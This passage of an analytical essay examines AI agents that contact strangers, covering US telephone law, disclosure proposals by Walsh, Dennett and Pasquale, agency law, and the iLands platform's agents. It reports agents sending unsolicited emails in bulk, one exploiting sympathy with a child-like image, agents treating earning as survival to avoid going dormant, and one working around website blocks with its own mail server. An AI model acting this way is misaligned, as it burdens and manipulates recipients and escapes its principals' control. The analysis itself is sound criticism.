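A Supreme Court decision about junk faxes has since made the FCC's rulings easier to challenge in court. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, a medical practice sued a healthcare company under the TCPA over unsolicited faxes. During the case, the FCC declared that the Act's fax restrictions did not cover faxes received through an online service, and the lower courts treated that declaration as binding. In June 2025, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that a district court in such a case must interpret the statute for itself, giving the agency's interpretation "appropriate respect" but with no duty to follow it.

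A company sued over an AI agent's calls can therefore argue that the FCC misread the word "artificial". Its most promising argument is that the machines Congress had in mind in 1991 played messages at people, whereas an agent listens and replies. The clause on home lines supports this reading because it refers to using a voice "to deliver a message", but the clause on mobile phones does not contain those words. A computer-synthesised voice is also artificial in the ordinary sense, however well the computer converses. Most courts could probably reach the FCC's result from the statute alone.

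Some of the FCC's other interpretations look more vulnerable to legal challenge. The statute requires "prior express consent", and the FCC added the requirement that consent to telemarketing be in writing. The FCC also treats texts as "calls", which courts are beginning to question, according to GALA's *FCC Delays Revoke All Consent Rule for Robocalls and Text Messages*. Exemptions from the consent rule are easier to defend because Congress expressly authorised the FCC to create them.

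Recipients can also use *McLaughlin* to ask a court to reject an FCC interpretation of the Act that favours callers, so a company that follows FCC guidance exactly may still lose a lawsuit. The decision does not stop the FCC from applying its own ruling when it investigates callers.

### Three calls in thirty days

The FCC lets some callers use an artificial voice on home landlines without consent, but limits how often they may call. The limit for noncommercial calls is three from the same caller to a line in any 30-day period, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026). The caller must also offer an automated opt-out and keep a list of people who do not want its calls. The same limit applies to commercial calls that contain no advertising or telemarketing.

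The FCC allows three calls within 30 days without the recipient's consent. A fourth is unlawful even if it is polite and truthful and the caller is owed money. The harassment statutes do not set a specific number of calls.

On 31 August 2026 Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, asked the FCC to extend this arrangement to mobile phones. If granted, its petition would let anyone use an artificial voice, including an AI-generated one, to make noncommercial political calls to mobiles without prior consent. The group offered to accept the three-call cap, the automated opt-out and the do-not-call list, and agreed that recipients should not pay for the calls. None of these conditions would require callers to tell voters that the voice is AI.

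Club for Growth argued that the current rules chill political speech. It said AI calls would help campaigns reach voters in more languages and make polls more accurate, KSAT reports. It also pointed out that the FCC already exempts some calls to mobile phones about package deliveries and bank accounts. That comparison is weak, because a delivery company calls someone who is expecting a package, while a campaign chooses whom to call for its own reasons.

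Opponents worried about deception as well as the number of calls. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology told the Associated Press that the change would create "a huge opportunity for abuse" close to an election. Other laws against deceiving or intimidating voters would have remained, but the consent rule is easier to enforce because the FCC need not prove that a message was false. In 2020 two hoaxers, Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman, sent robocalls to tens of thousands of people, mainly in majority-Black areas, falsely warning that voting by mail could lead to arrest and debt collection. The FCC fined them about $5 million for calling mobile phones without consent.

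A cap of three calls per caller would also do little to limit the total number of calls a person receives. If twenty political groups each used an agent, a voter could lawfully receive sixty calls in a month.

On 20 October, two weeks before the midterm elections, the FCC said it did not intend to propose such changes before the vote, according to Cole (2026), in *FCC Making 'Zero' Plans To Ease Political Robocall Rules*. AI-voiced political calls to mobiles therefore still required consent during the campaign. The FCC's statement did not cover later elections.

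### The new rules on withdrawing consent

People can withdraw their consent to artificial-voice calls, and the FCC has changed the rules for doing so. It adopted an order on 30 September 2026 that took effect on 25 November, according to the National Law Review (2026). A 2024 rule let people withdraw consent by any reasonable method. It would also have required callers to treat one opt-out as covering all their robocalls and robotexts. The FCC twice postponed this requirement, which it called "revoke all", and has now replaced it.

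When someone opts out of an informational call, one with no advertising or telemarketing, the caller may now stop only that category of message. The FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), a draft published three weeks before the vote, gives the example of someone who opts out of payment reminders. Under the "revoke all" rule, the company would also have had to stop sending that person fraud alerts and notices of power cuts. The draft cites a bankers' survey in which 62% of respondents worried about losing all their bank's messages, including fraud alerts. No commenter on the proposal opposed changing the rule, though some wanted callers to also offer a way to stop all messages.

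The narrower rule makes sense for a bank that sends a few types of message, but it works less well for AI agents, which can easily come up with new reasons to call. A property company's agent might call a tenant about late rent, then an inspection, then a lease renewal. If these count as separate categories, the tenant may have to opt out three times. The FCC acknowledged that some people would have to make more than one request, but considered the burden minimal.

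A person who opts out of one advertising or telemarketing call withdraws consent to all future marketing robocalls and robotexts from that caller. Under separate do-not-call rules, the request can also cover the caller's affiliates if the person would reasonably expect it to.

The order also lets callers designate one or more of three ways for people to opt out: an automated voice or key-press option during the call, a reply to a text with a standard word such as "stop", or a website or telephone number for opt-outs. Callers must clearly disclose the chosen method on the call or in the text, and may then ignore requests made any other way. Callers that designate no method must honour any reasonable request.

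Companies had complained that they had to employ people to read unusual opt-out requests. One trade group claimed that some litigants avoided clear opt-out instructions and used ambiguous phrases to manufacture lawsuits. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, accepted exclusive opt-out methods if they were easy, automated and clearly disclosed. In its draft, the FCC rejected a proposal to let callers insist on methods set by other agencies' rules, such as written notice to a debt collector.

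These arguments make more sense for recordings than for AI agents. A recording cannot understand "please don't ring me again", so somebody has to process the request separately, but an agent can understand it immediately. Yet the rule allows an agent to hear a spoken refusal and ring again the following week if its principal has designated a website as the only opt-out method and the call clearly mentions that website. Telemarketing calls and calls made under an exemption must still offer the opt-out methods that other FCC rules prescribe.

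A caller must act on a valid opt-out within a reasonable time and no later than ten business days. The FCC has asked whether to cut this limit to seven, and whether callers that accept opt-outs only through an automated method should have to act faster than others. It has also asked whether callers must offer a single step to stop all messages, whether people should always be able to opt out by replying to a text, how far an opt-out should apply across affiliated companies, and whether callers may send a message to confirm or clarify a request. The first round of comments closed on 25 November, and replies are due by 28 December 2026.

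### California's live introduction

California's Public Utilities Code regulates automatic dialling-announcing devices, which store or generate telephone numbers and play recorded messages. Anyone using one must normally have a person introduce the call in an "unrecorded, natural voice". That person must state the nature of the call, identify any business behind it, and ask whether the recipient agrees to hear the recording before it is played.

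Under Assembly Bill 2905, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2024, the live speaker must also say during this introduction if the recorded message uses an artificial voice. The law took effect on 1 January 2025 and defines an artificial voice as one that AI has generated or significantly altered. A violation can cost up to $500. California's requirement applies to recorded calls and is similar to an announcement that the FCC only proposed.

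The California rule fits AI agents poorly because it applies to prerecorded messages, and an agent that composes each reply during the conversation has not recorded anything beforehand. To include agents, a court would have to stretch "prerecorded" a long way to cover speech generated a moment earlier. The TCPA avoids this problem because it covers calls that use either an artificial or a prerecorded voice. If the California rule did apply, an agent could not begin a call without a person on the line, and its principal would lose most of the benefit of using an agent.

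### Phoning the landlord about the deposit

Suppose the tenant's agent makes thirty telephone calls about the deposit instead of sending thirty emails. Whether the calls are lawful depends first on which number the agent calls. If it calls the landline at the landlord's business office, neither the TCPA's consent rule nor the three-call cap applies. The agent must still give the tenant's name at the start of each call and a telephone number by the end.

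On the landlord's home landline, the agent can make up to three calls in 30 days without consent, because a private claim for a deposit is not a commercial call. This exemption applies only if the agent also gives the landlord an automated way to opt out. A general-purpose agent not designed for telephone campaigns may well lack one, and then even its first call is not exempt.

A small landlord's number is most likely a mobile. If the landlord put that number in the lease, the FCC's interpretation since 1992 suggests that the landlord consented to calls about the tenancy, which surely include calls about a deposit dispute. If the agent found a second, private number by searching the web, the landlord never agreed to calls there. Thirty calls to that number could cost the tenant $15,000, or $45,000 if a court found that the tenant acted willfully or knowingly. The tenant could owe the landlord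 far more than the deposit, even if the original claim was valid.

The landlord's consent to calls at the number in the lease lasts until the landlord withdraws it. Telling the agent "stop calling me" during a call should be enough, because the tenant has probably not designated an exclusive method for withdrawing consent. The tenant must then comply within a reasonable time, up to ten business days. An agent that calls twice every business day could make twenty more calls in that period, although a court might well decide that a reasonable time is only minutes for software that understood the request.

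Whether the tenant "made" the calls is less certain. The FCC considers who took the steps necessary to place a call, and whether anyone else was so involved that they should count as having initiated it. The tenant may never have mentioned phone calls to the agent. A court could hold the tenant responsible for starting the agent, or hold the provider responsible if its product selected and dialled numbers without the tenant's involvement.

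California's live-introduction rule probably adds no requirement in this case. The agent does not play a recording. The rule also exempts devices that do not dial at random or in sequence and that deliver messages only to people who have an established relationship with the user, as a landlord and a recent tenant plausibly do. The agent can therefore make its calls in a convincing human voice without saying that it is an AI. If the landlord asks whether a person is speaking, neither the TCPA nor the California rule requires the agent to answer truthfully.

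## The case that disclosure makes contact legitimate

An agent that claims to be human when a landlord asks has deceived the landlord, regardless of what telephone law allows. Some people think that deception is the main thing wrong with agents contacting strangers. They argue that an agent that says what it is and whom it acts for is in the same position as a secretary or a lawyer who writes on a client's behalf, and the recipient can deal with it or decline.

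### Courtesy meant for a person

People are generous to strangers partly because they assume the strangers are human. They explain why they are refusing a request, wait while a caller looks for a pen, and assume that someone who writes a long thank-you note means it. An agent that hides that it is an AI gets this treatment by deceiving them.

Before AI agents could make convincing calls, the AI researcher Toby Walsh proposed a law requiring AI systems to identify themselves. In *Turing's Red Flag*, Walsh (2015) named the law after Alan Turing, whose test is whether a machine can pass for a human, and after a British act of 1865 that required someone to walk ahead of motor vehicles with a red flag. Designers would have to make autonomous systems unlikely to be mistaken for anything else. The systems would also have to identify themselves at the start of every interaction, even with another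 machine. Walsh argues that if you send a bot to buy a car, you want it to be told whether it is bargaining with a person or with the dealer's bot.

Walsh worries that an AI could impersonate someone the recipient trusts, and that people might assume it has human abilities it lacks. Laura Mack may have made the second mistake when she relied on emails about her eviction date. Walsh accepts that some pretence might be useful, for example in interactive fiction, and that society might repeal the law once AI systems become common, as Britain dropped the red flag in 1896. The comparison with cars is weakest here, because cars remained easy to recognise once they were common, while agents sending more email won't make a fluent email from one any easier to recognise.

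The philosopher Daniel Dennett was more concerned with trust in society as a whole. In a 2023 essay for *The Atlantic*, quoted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he called AI systems that pass for human "counterfeit people" and warned that they would damage trust enormously even if people learned to expose them. Shopkeepers lose money when they accept forged banknotes, and the forgeries also make shopkeepers suspicious of customers with real ones. Similarly, a tenant who writes her own letter may get a colder reading because the landlord suspects a machine wrote it. A recipient who doesn't mind being fooled cannot excuse this harm, because it falls on other people.

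Dennett wanted much more than a label. He called for banning the making or passing on of counterfeit people, holding the makers liable, and requiring watermarks that phones and computers would detect automatically. An agent that discloses that it is an AI is presumably not counterfeit in his sense. But he also feared that such systems would control people's attention by distracting and confusing them, and a label does not make a message less distracting.

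### How Google answered the objection

In May 2018 Google demonstrated Duplex, a system that telephoned restaurants and hair salons to make bookings. According to *Google Duplex* (Leviathan and Matias, 2018), its engineers had added "hmm"s and "uh"s partly to signal that the system was still processing. The announcement called transparency "a key part" of the service but left open how Duplex would introduce itself.

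Fortune (2018) reported that the people who answered the demonstration calls apparently had no idea they were talking to a machine. It quoted the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who called the performance "horrifying" and said the hesitations were there to deceive. Google responded within days that it would release Duplex "with disclosure built in", but did not explain to BuzzFeed News how this would work (*Google Says Its Human-Sounding Robot Will Identify Itself On Phone Calls*).

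By late June, the calls had a new opening. In one sample, Duplex introduced itself as "Google's automated booking service" and said it would record the call, though it kept its hesitations (Nakashima, 2018, *Google prepping its Duplex bot for a summer rollout*). Google's Scott Huffman said that people had hung up on an early, stilted version and that bookings succeeded more often as the voice became more natural. This is a reasonable defence if the recipient has heard the introduction, because an "um" can then make the conversation easier without hiding anything. Walsh's first requirement is stricter, since someone who misses the introduction could still mistake the voice for a person's.

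Nakashima also describes a test in which a reporter played a restaurant employee and objected to the recording. Duplex promised a call on an unrecorded line. A human operator called within minutes, completed the booking and said that the restaurant would receive no more Duplex calls. John Havens, who ran an ethics programme at the engineering association IEEE, said it would be "great" if this became the norm. Walsh had imagined a similar choice, in which a recorded notice lets people press 1 to speak to a person instead of an AI.

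Google's newer products keep the introduction and add other limits. TechSpot's *Hate calling businesses?* reports that in 2025 Google's automated calls began with an announcement that the system was calling from Google on behalf of a user, and that Google limited how many calls each user could request. A business can opt out in its settings or, according to Google, by telling the caller "Please stop calling my business."

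In September 2026 Google released an experimental feature called Call for Me to some US owners of its Pixel 11 phone. Its AI assistant, Gemini, calls from the user's own number and introduces itself, while the user can follow a live transcript and take over, according to The Indian Express' *Google's Gemini AI assistant can now call businesses for you*. Using the user's number is a form of principal disclosure, because a business that calls back should reach the user. Google also sets a daily limit on calls but has not said what it is, according to Finance.ua's *Google розширює Gemini для дзвінків до магазинів і ресторанів*. Google evidently thinks the number of calls should be limited even when the assistant introduces itself honestly.

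### Someone to answer for the message

A recipient cannot tell from "I am an AI" who is responsible. In *The New Laws of Robotics*, the law professor Frank Pasquale proposes four rules for people who build robots and AI systems. One forbids counterfeiting humanity, much as Walsh and Dennett would. Another is that the systems "must always indicate the identity of their creator(s), controller(s), and owner(s)".

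Pasquale accepts that some systems may escape their makers' control, but argues that a person or organisation should still be responsible for them. Requiring a designated responsible party would also discourage people from releasing systems that nobody wants to answer for. Holding corporations to account is already a problem, Pasquale told The Jakarta Post (2019), and robots that nobody can attribute to a person or company would make it worse.

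The rule's requirement to name the controller as well as the creator matters. The email to Rob Pike named the model that wrote it, and some readers blamed the model's supplier instead of the project that ran the agent. A recipient who wants the messages to stop right away usually needs to reach the principal, who controls the agent, while one who thinks the product is badly designed needs to reach the provider. Pasquale would also require the original creator to build in constraints that record what influences the system as it changes. Anyone who disabled those constraints would become responsible for what the system did next.

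### What agency law does about hidden principals

Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, has long dealt with representatives who do not say whom they represent. Suppose a human broker agrees to buy a car for $31,000 on behalf of a customer named Dana, and Dana then refuses to pay. Whom the dealer can sue depends on what the broker disclosed:

- If the broker named Dana, she is a disclosed principal. The contract is between Dana and the dealer, and the broker normally owes nothing.
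- If the broker mentioned "a client" without naming her, Dana is an unidentified principal. The dealer can usually hold the broker to the contract as well as Dana.
- If the dealer thought the broker was the buyer, Dana is an undisclosed principal. The broker is liable as if he had bought the car for himself, and Dana is liable too.

These rules let the dealer rely on whoever seemed to be making the promise. A dealer who has never heard of Dana can only have judged whether the broker could pay. The rules also reward disclosure, as Desai and Riedl explain in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026). The broker knows who the customer is and can easily tell the dealer, and if he does, he avoids having to pay for the car himself. Any lawsuit is also likely to be cheaper, because it involves one defendant instead of two.

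Rasmusen's *Agency Law and Contract Formation* (2001) suggests that many agency rules follow a similar logic and place the loss on whoever could have avoided it with the least effort or expense. It also offers an efficiency explanation for the undisclosed principal rule. Dana also cannot use secrecy to escape a bad bargain. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of US law, an undisclosed principal may not rely on private instructions that give the agent less authority than an outsider would reasonably expect. If Dana had told the broker to stop at $29,000, she might still owe $31,000.

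The broker can still hide Dana's name, but he is personally liable if he does. Some brokers will accept that liability to protect a customer's privacy.

### An agent that nobody can sue

An AI agent cannot bear that liability. The American Law Institute defines an agent as a "person", and software has no money to buy the car. If the AI hides Dana's name, the dealer has a claim against Dana, whom he may be unable to find, but none against the agent that made the promise. The rule therefore gives the AI no incentive to disclose, because, as Desai and Riedl point out, software does not fear liability.

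One remedy is to put pressure on the company that developed the agent. Riedl and Desai propose training agents to disclose their principals as part of being honest, and suggest that courts may hold developers liable for harm when an agent hides whom it works for. Developers would then bear some of the risk that a human broker bears, which would give them a reason to build agents that name their principals. They could not easily ensure, however, that users gave their real names.

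Knowing which company an AI agent represents helps people seek redress when it misleads them. Desai and Riedl describe a case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount. When he claimed it, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument in 2024. The customer knew whose chatbot had misled him, but if an agent had made the same promise without identifying the company behind it, he would have had to find the company before he could make his case.

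The analogy is also weak because most unsolicited messages do not lead to a contract. Rob Pike did not agree to buy anything by receiving a thank-you note, and the tenant's right to the deposit comes from the lease and state law, not from anything the landlord agrees with the agent. The rules about who is a party to a contract therefore do not apply in these cases. When an agent does make a purchase, the shop's software will usually require payment details that identify the buyer or a bank, as Riedl and Desai point out, but an agent can send thirty emails without giving anyone a card number.

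Agency law treats harm outside contracts differently. According to the American Law Institute, an employer is liable for wrongs an employee commits within the scope of the job, even if the work is unpaid. This liability does not depend on whether the employee disclosed whom he worked for. If courts applied this rule to AI agents by analogy, the tenant would be equally liable for harassment whether or not the agent named him. Naming the tenant would still help the landlord, who cannot complain to or sue somebody he cannot identify, but this practical benefit is smaller than the contract rules might suggest.

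### Claims that people have no time to pursue

Some people also defend disclosure because they want agents to be able to do useful work. Leviathan and Matias argued that automated calls could help people who have hearing impairments, do not speak the local language, or can only deal with a booking outside business hours. Businesses could also benefit, because fewer customers need to call a shop if Google rings it once about its holiday hours and publishes the answer. Oren Dobronsky, whose restaurant hosted Google's demonstration, expected more business because some people don't bother to phone for a table.

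Restaurants usually want bookings, so contacting them is an easy case. A landlord who has kept a deposit would rather not hear from the tenant, and here the argument for agents is fairness. A refund of a few hundred dollars may not be worth several evenings of writing letters and waiting on hold, and whoever holds the money can profit from that. Rich people have long paid assistants and lawyers to pursue such claims, and large companies already use chatbots to answer the people who make them. An agent gives an ordinary tenant some of the same persistence.

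An agent with a genuine claim also has little need to conceal anything. A landlord who owes a tenant a deposit owes it whether a person or a program asks for it. If honest agents identify themselves, recipients have less reason to treat every automated message as a scam. A ban on all agent contact would block the tenant's request along with the spam.

After receiving a sales pitch from an agent, Kgomo proposed that an agent's right to initiate contact should come with a verifiable account of its delegation, as well as a name and an AI label. The message would disclose that it comes from an agent, name the person or organisation that authorised it, state what the agent may do on their behalf, and give the recipient a way to contact someone who can stop the agent or take responsibility for it. An email could, for example, carry a stamp that traces it back to a human.

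In such a message, the agent might tell the landlord that it writes for a named former tenant, that it may request the full deposit and arrange payment, and that it may not accept less or threaten a lawsuit. It would also give a telephone number that the tenant answers. Unlike ordinary disclosure, this would let the landlord send an objection to a person instead of an inbox that only the agent reads, and it would require the tenant to decide what "get the deposit back" allows before the first email goes out. She could do this without revealing the lowest sum she would take.

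The permission also has to cover the contact itself. Kgomo describes an email to the philosopher Toby Ord from an agent that introduced itself as a journalist and said that a human reviewed its publication decisions. Human review of publication decisions did not establish that a human had approved contacting Ord.

### Thirty honest messages

Suppose the tenant's agent follows Kgomo's proposal in every email. The landlord knows that an AI is writing, knows who sent it and why, and can telephone the tenant. Nobody has deceived the landlord, and someone is accountable for the messages. But to conclude that sending thirty of them is acceptable, the argument also needs the premise that contact can wrong a person only by deceiving them or by leaving nobody accountable.

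That premise is false. A neighbour who knocks on your door thirty times in two weeks is a nuisance even if he gives his name each time and had a good reason for the first visit. Walsh, Dennett and Pasquale give reasons to object to concealment, but someone who accepts all of them can still object to repeated contact from an agent that identifies itself.

Supporters could instead argue that a disclosed agent may do whatever a human representative may do. This premise is more plausible, but it does not justify thirty emails either. Most people would accept a demand letter and four reminders from a tenant's lawyer, but not several messages a day to a private address that the landlord never gave out.

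A better premise is that the recipient can easily ask the sender to stop and that the sender will comply. If the landlord could have stopped the emails with one reply and chose not to, the later ones are easier to defend. Silence is still weak evidence of consent, because the landlord may have missed the emails or given up reading them. The landlord also cannot safely filter them out, since one may contain a settlement offer or notice of a court date.

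The landlord has less reason to complain than most recipients, because returning the deposit or itemising the deductions would probably have ended the emails on day 23. This is a good reason to tolerate more reminders from the tenant's agent than from one selling software, but that reason depends on the debt and would apply equally if the tenant had written every email herself. For recipients like Rob Pike, who owed nobody a reply, disclosure can justify a second message only if they had a real chance to refuse it and the agent would have obeyed a refusal.

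## The case that disclosure shifts the burden to recipients

Before people can refuse a message, they have to open it, work out what the sender wants and decide whether to answer. An AI label doesn't spare them this work, and adding one takes the sender almost no effort, because software can put the same sentence in every email. Critics therefore argue that a rule requiring only disclosure lets agents write to anyone and leaves recipients to sort through the messages.

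JayJay makes this argument from experience in *I Posted on Hacker News. Two AI Agents Emailed Me*. JayJay develops a database program called DB Pro and mentioned it in a comment on the forum Hacker News in August 2026. Two agents found the comment, looked up an email address and sent sales pitches, and both volunteered that they were AI. JayJay gives them credit for that but compares their emails to a recorded sales call, which is no more welcome when it announces that it is a recording.

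One of the two agents came from iLands, which also hosts "Christopher", whose email left Kgomo unsure who was responsible for it. In August and September 2026, iLands agents wrote to journalists, lawyers, academics and others who had never heard of the platform. The agents were mostly open about being AI, so the case shows how far identity disclosure helps recipients.

### Agents that pay for their own computing

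The start-up PawLogic released iLands to the public on 27 July 2026. Users create an agent with a name, a personality and a purpose, and can then leave it to run. Each agent has a balance of tokens, which it spends whenever it thinks, writes or uses a tool. It keeps what it earns and goes dormant when the balance runs out, according to PawLogic's *iLands launches* (2026).

PawLogic's founder, Kaixin Tang, gave these figures in a post that the technology writer Ernie Smith (2026) reproduced on 10 September. About 1,000 tokens pay for $1 of computing. New agents start with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens and spend an average of about 230 a day, so their starting balance lasts about 13 to 43 days. An agent with no tokens left enters "Deep Rest", which Tang describes as recoverable. At the time of the post, 173 of more than 27,000 agents were in that state.

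Tang said users still bought about 80% of all tokens to top up their agents' balances, according to Inc. Russia. Agents can also earn tokens by selling services. A $20 sale would cover nearly three months of average spending, so an agent with email access and a shrinking balance has good reason to look for customers, even if nobody tells it to write to strangers. Tang later said a review had found no instruction from the platform and no human coordination behind the emails. That may well be true, but PawLogic designed the token system and gave the agents the ability to send email.

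### What the emails asked for

The news site Futurism received more than a dozen of these emails in six weeks, all with "AI agent" in the subject line. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that many of the agents sought payment for writing articles, and that one offer was the chance to "name any street on Earth". An agent called Yun wrote that it had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20 and had received no orders in 26 days. It called looking for work "a survival mechanic". Its profile picture seemed to show a child, and its appeal relied on sympathy for a child in need even though it had disclosed that it was an AI.

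Koebler (2026), in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*, lists some of the offers that AI agents sent to the news site 404 Media. One agent offered to check an article's facts for $20. Another claimed to be watching unsecured surveillance cameras and offered to describe what it saw for a fee, and a third asked for money to explain what an AI agent is. Volunteers who run servers for the social network Mastodon also received messages, according to TecnoAndroid's *iLands*.

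Smith, who publishes the newsletter Tedium, first heard from an agent named Leo Ashford. It told him that his website's error page repeated a myth about the origin of the number 404, then offered its services as a researcher. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) explains that this angered him more than ordinary spam because he does similar research for a living as a freelancer, and he was spending working time on emails from agents offering to do it for about $25.

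Many of the agents also disclosed their purpose, admitting that they needed money for tokens, but naming a principal was harder. In *Ass-Kissing AI Agents Are Disrupting My Life*, the science writer John Horgan (2026) describes asking an agent called Wren who it worked for and who would get the $30 it wanted. Wren answered that it had no employer or client, and that the human who had "awakened" it did not direct its work or take any of the money. If that is accurate, Wren had disclosed everything it could, and Horgan could still complain only to the platform.

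### Forty emails in a week

Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who studies AI consciousness, began noticing the emails on 9 September. He soon wrote on X that he had received at least 30, some of them within half an hour of each other. By 15 September, when 404 Media published its article, he put the number at about 40 over the previous week. According to Mint (2026), *Nature* reported on 25 September that he had received more than 50 in one week.

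All three figures fit a rate of about five to seven emails a day, so the rise does not prove that the emails were arriving faster. Sebo called the second figure a rough count, and *Nature*'s may cover a different week or a fuller count of the same one. Nearly all the emails began by mentioning Sebo's research, and most then asked for a donation or offered paid work. Smith reported a similar rate over a shorter time, with at least six emails in two days and more than a dozen in three.

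Tang apologised to Sebo on X and wrote that, although nobody had orchestrated the emails, "the burden on recipients is just as real." iLands had added an unsubscribe option, and Koebler confirmed that it could stop all email from the platform. Tang said the company was still reviewing rate limits, controls to stop contact, and "cross-agent deduplication", which presumably means preventing several agents from writing to the same person.

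Deduplication matters because it's possible that no single agent was persistent. JayJay thinks that an agent should stop after one message unless the person replies. Forty agents could each follow that rule and still send Sebo forty emails. Those forty would be fewer than one in a thousand of the roughly 70,000 agents that the founders said were active. The platform can count all forty emails, even though an agent writing to Sebo for the first time might have no information about the others.

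PawLogic already limited its agents in some ways, and its launch announcement mentions a daily cap on the tokens they could transfer to one another. The company told *Nature* that it also had spam filters and platform rules, but co-founder Lijin Chen said it could not guarantee that agents would never behave maliciously, especially if users pushed them to. By 25 September, the platform's own counter showed more than 81,000 active agents, about three times the number in Tang's earlier post.

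### One email to Rob Pike

The AI Village email to Rob Pike in December 2025 caused anger even though it was a single message. It was labelled, asked him for nothing and might take a minute to read. Willison still understood the rage, because a thank-you note from an AI system cannot feel meaningful. A thank-you note is worth reading because somebody felt grateful enough to write it. Pike could tell from the label that nobody had, which was useful to know but could not give him back the time or make the note worth having.

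The AI Village agents counted an act as kind whether or not it pleased anyone. An agent on iLands gains only if somebody pays, but it uses no more tokens to send an annoying email than a welcome one.

The two projects also responded differently to complaints. When AI Village's operators told their agents to stop sending unsolicited email, they protected everyone the agents might have written to, including people who had never heard of the project. An unsubscribe link helps only people who have already received an email and taken the trouble to find the link. AI Village could act more easily because it ran a small group of agents and set their goals itself, while iLands hosts agents that its users create. But if users buy about 80% of the tokens, iLands could probably stop its agents from emailing strangers without closing down.

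### Why a relevant email takes longer to refuse

Most people can delete an advertisement for miracle pills after reading the subject line, but not an email that correctly describes their work and claims to have found a mistake in it. Smith had to read Leo Ashford's argument to tell whether the agent was right about his error page. If it was, Smith had something to fix, whether an AI or a person had written to him.

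Wren's email took even more of Horgan's attention. It described a dispute in *Nature* about whether science is becoming less disruptive, which Horgan had covered in 2023, and mentioned that one dataset included the *Captain Underpants* children's books. Horgan was impressed, although one of the scientists had already told him about the dispute. Wren disclosed that it was an AI only after four paragraphs on the subject, just before offering a longer report for $30. By then Horgan had done most of the reading that a label might have spared him. He wrote back, read the reply and then looked up iLands.

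Some requests also require careful judgement. An iLands agent emailed Adrian Barnett, a statistician at Queensland University of Technology, to ask for his data on possibly fraudulent research papers. The agent said it was an AI and promised not to share the data. According to newmoney's *Όταν η AI γίνεται επιχειρηματίας*, Barnett refused because the data was sensitive and he did not know where it would end up or who would benefit. Knowing the sender was an AI gave him a reason for caution, but he still had to consider the request.

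Before AI agents, somebody had probably spent a few minutes writing any email that contained a specific observation about its recipient. JayJay points out that the time this took limited how many people could receive one. An agent can write a different, accurate observation for every person it finds. Recipients who learned to read personal emails more carefully than mass mailings now give that care to messages that no person spent time writing.

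Tang's figures give a rough idea of the imbalance. The average iLands agent spent about 23 cents a day on everything it did. If we assume a reader's time is worth $30 an hour, 28 seconds of reading costs the same amount. An agent may spend more than average on a day when it researches and writes to people, but it can write to several people that day.

Politeness can add to the burden, since many people feel they owe a courteous stranger an answer. Inc. Russia reports that Sebo did not reply to the agents, partly because there were so many and partly because he was unsure how to respond to them. An agent's claim that it needs money to survive also raises a question he studies professionally, so he has more reason than most people to consider it.

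### A calculation, with and without a label

A recipient's weekly burden is the number of messages multiplied by the time spent on each. This example uses Sebo's count of about 40 messages a week. Nobody timed him, so the times below are assumptions chosen to show how the calculation works. Suppose an unlabelled message takes 60 seconds to read, judge and delete, and a clear label at the top cuts this to 30. Suppose also that software could recognise the label and move the message to a separate folder, where glancing at the subject line takes two seconds.

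| | 40 messages a week | 80 messages a week |
|---|---|---|
| No label (60 seconds each) | 40 minutes | 80 minutes |
| Label that a person reads (30 seconds each) | 20 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Label that software filters (2 seconds each) | 1 minute 20 seconds | 2 minutes 40 seconds |

With 40 messages, the label saves the recipient 20 minutes a week. If the volume then doubles, the recipient is back to 40 minutes. Enough growth in volume cancels any saving per message. For example, a label that cuts the time per message to a third stops helping once the volume triples. The number of agents on iLands roughly tripled between Tang's post and late September. If email to Sebo had grown in proportion, he would have faced 120 messages a week, or an hour of reading at 30 seconds each.

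At 80 messages a week, labels still cut the recipient's work from 80 minutes to 40, so this calculation supports the critics only if labels cause the extra messages. That could happen if platforms or lawmakers treated disclosed contact as permitted contact, and users who had hesitated to have agents contact strangers began doing so. JayJay expects trouble when owners take a well-written email as permission to send any number of them. It is uncertain whether a disclosure law would have this effect, and the iLands emails are not evidence either way, because no such law prompted them.

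A label that software can filter changes the result much more than one that people have to read. At two seconds each, 1,200 messages a week would use up the original 40 minutes. The iLands emails were easy to filter. Smith's all came from the same domain, and Wren's ended with the same line about iLands as the email to JayJay. Once recipients noticed the pattern, they could have blocked the platform with one rule, as they have long done with other spam.

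A rule requiring AI agents to identify themselves would not catch agents outside its jurisdiction. *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces emails from two agents that disclosed that they were AI. One, Tenner, had 24 hours to increase a digital wallet's balance from $4.75 to $10 and had set up its own mail server. The other sent its email through another organisation's domain. Tenner wrote that websites had blocked it just as they would block an undeclared bot, and argued that this encourages bots to hide that they are bots.

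Email filters could create the same incentive, because senders whose labeled messages go to an unread folder may stop labeling them. If senders left the label off a quarter of the 40 messages, the recipient's weekly burden would rise from just over one minute to 11 minutes, and it would return to 40 minutes if they labeled none.

Filtering out messages labeled as AI-sent also removes some the recipient needs, such as a tenant's demand for the return of a deposit. A more capable filter could judge each message by its content. JayJay imagines an inbox agent that questions the sender and declines on its owner's behalf, but the recipient would then pay to run that agent.

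### What defenders of disclosure reply

Defenders can point out that the same emails would be worse without labels. *Laying it on thick*, by the writer Robin Sloan (May 2026), describes a sharp rise in flattering, customised emails that people had an AI write and send from their own accounts. Sloan considers them much worse than a mass mailing because they pretend that somebody knows and admires the recipient's work. They also make it harder for people with sincere messages to get attention. Labels help with this second harm if agents reliably identify themselves, because recipients can then trust unlabelled email more. JayJay, too, would rather receive a pitch openly sent by an agent than one posing as a handwritten note.

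The critics can accept all of this. They object to treating a label as sufficient, and their argument is not a reason to prefer hidden agents. JayJay asks for both disclosure and restraint, including a rule that an agent should write only to people its owner would have contacted personally. That rule would partly restore the limit that human effort once set, but it would be hard to apply on iLands if users create agents and let them choose their own contacts.

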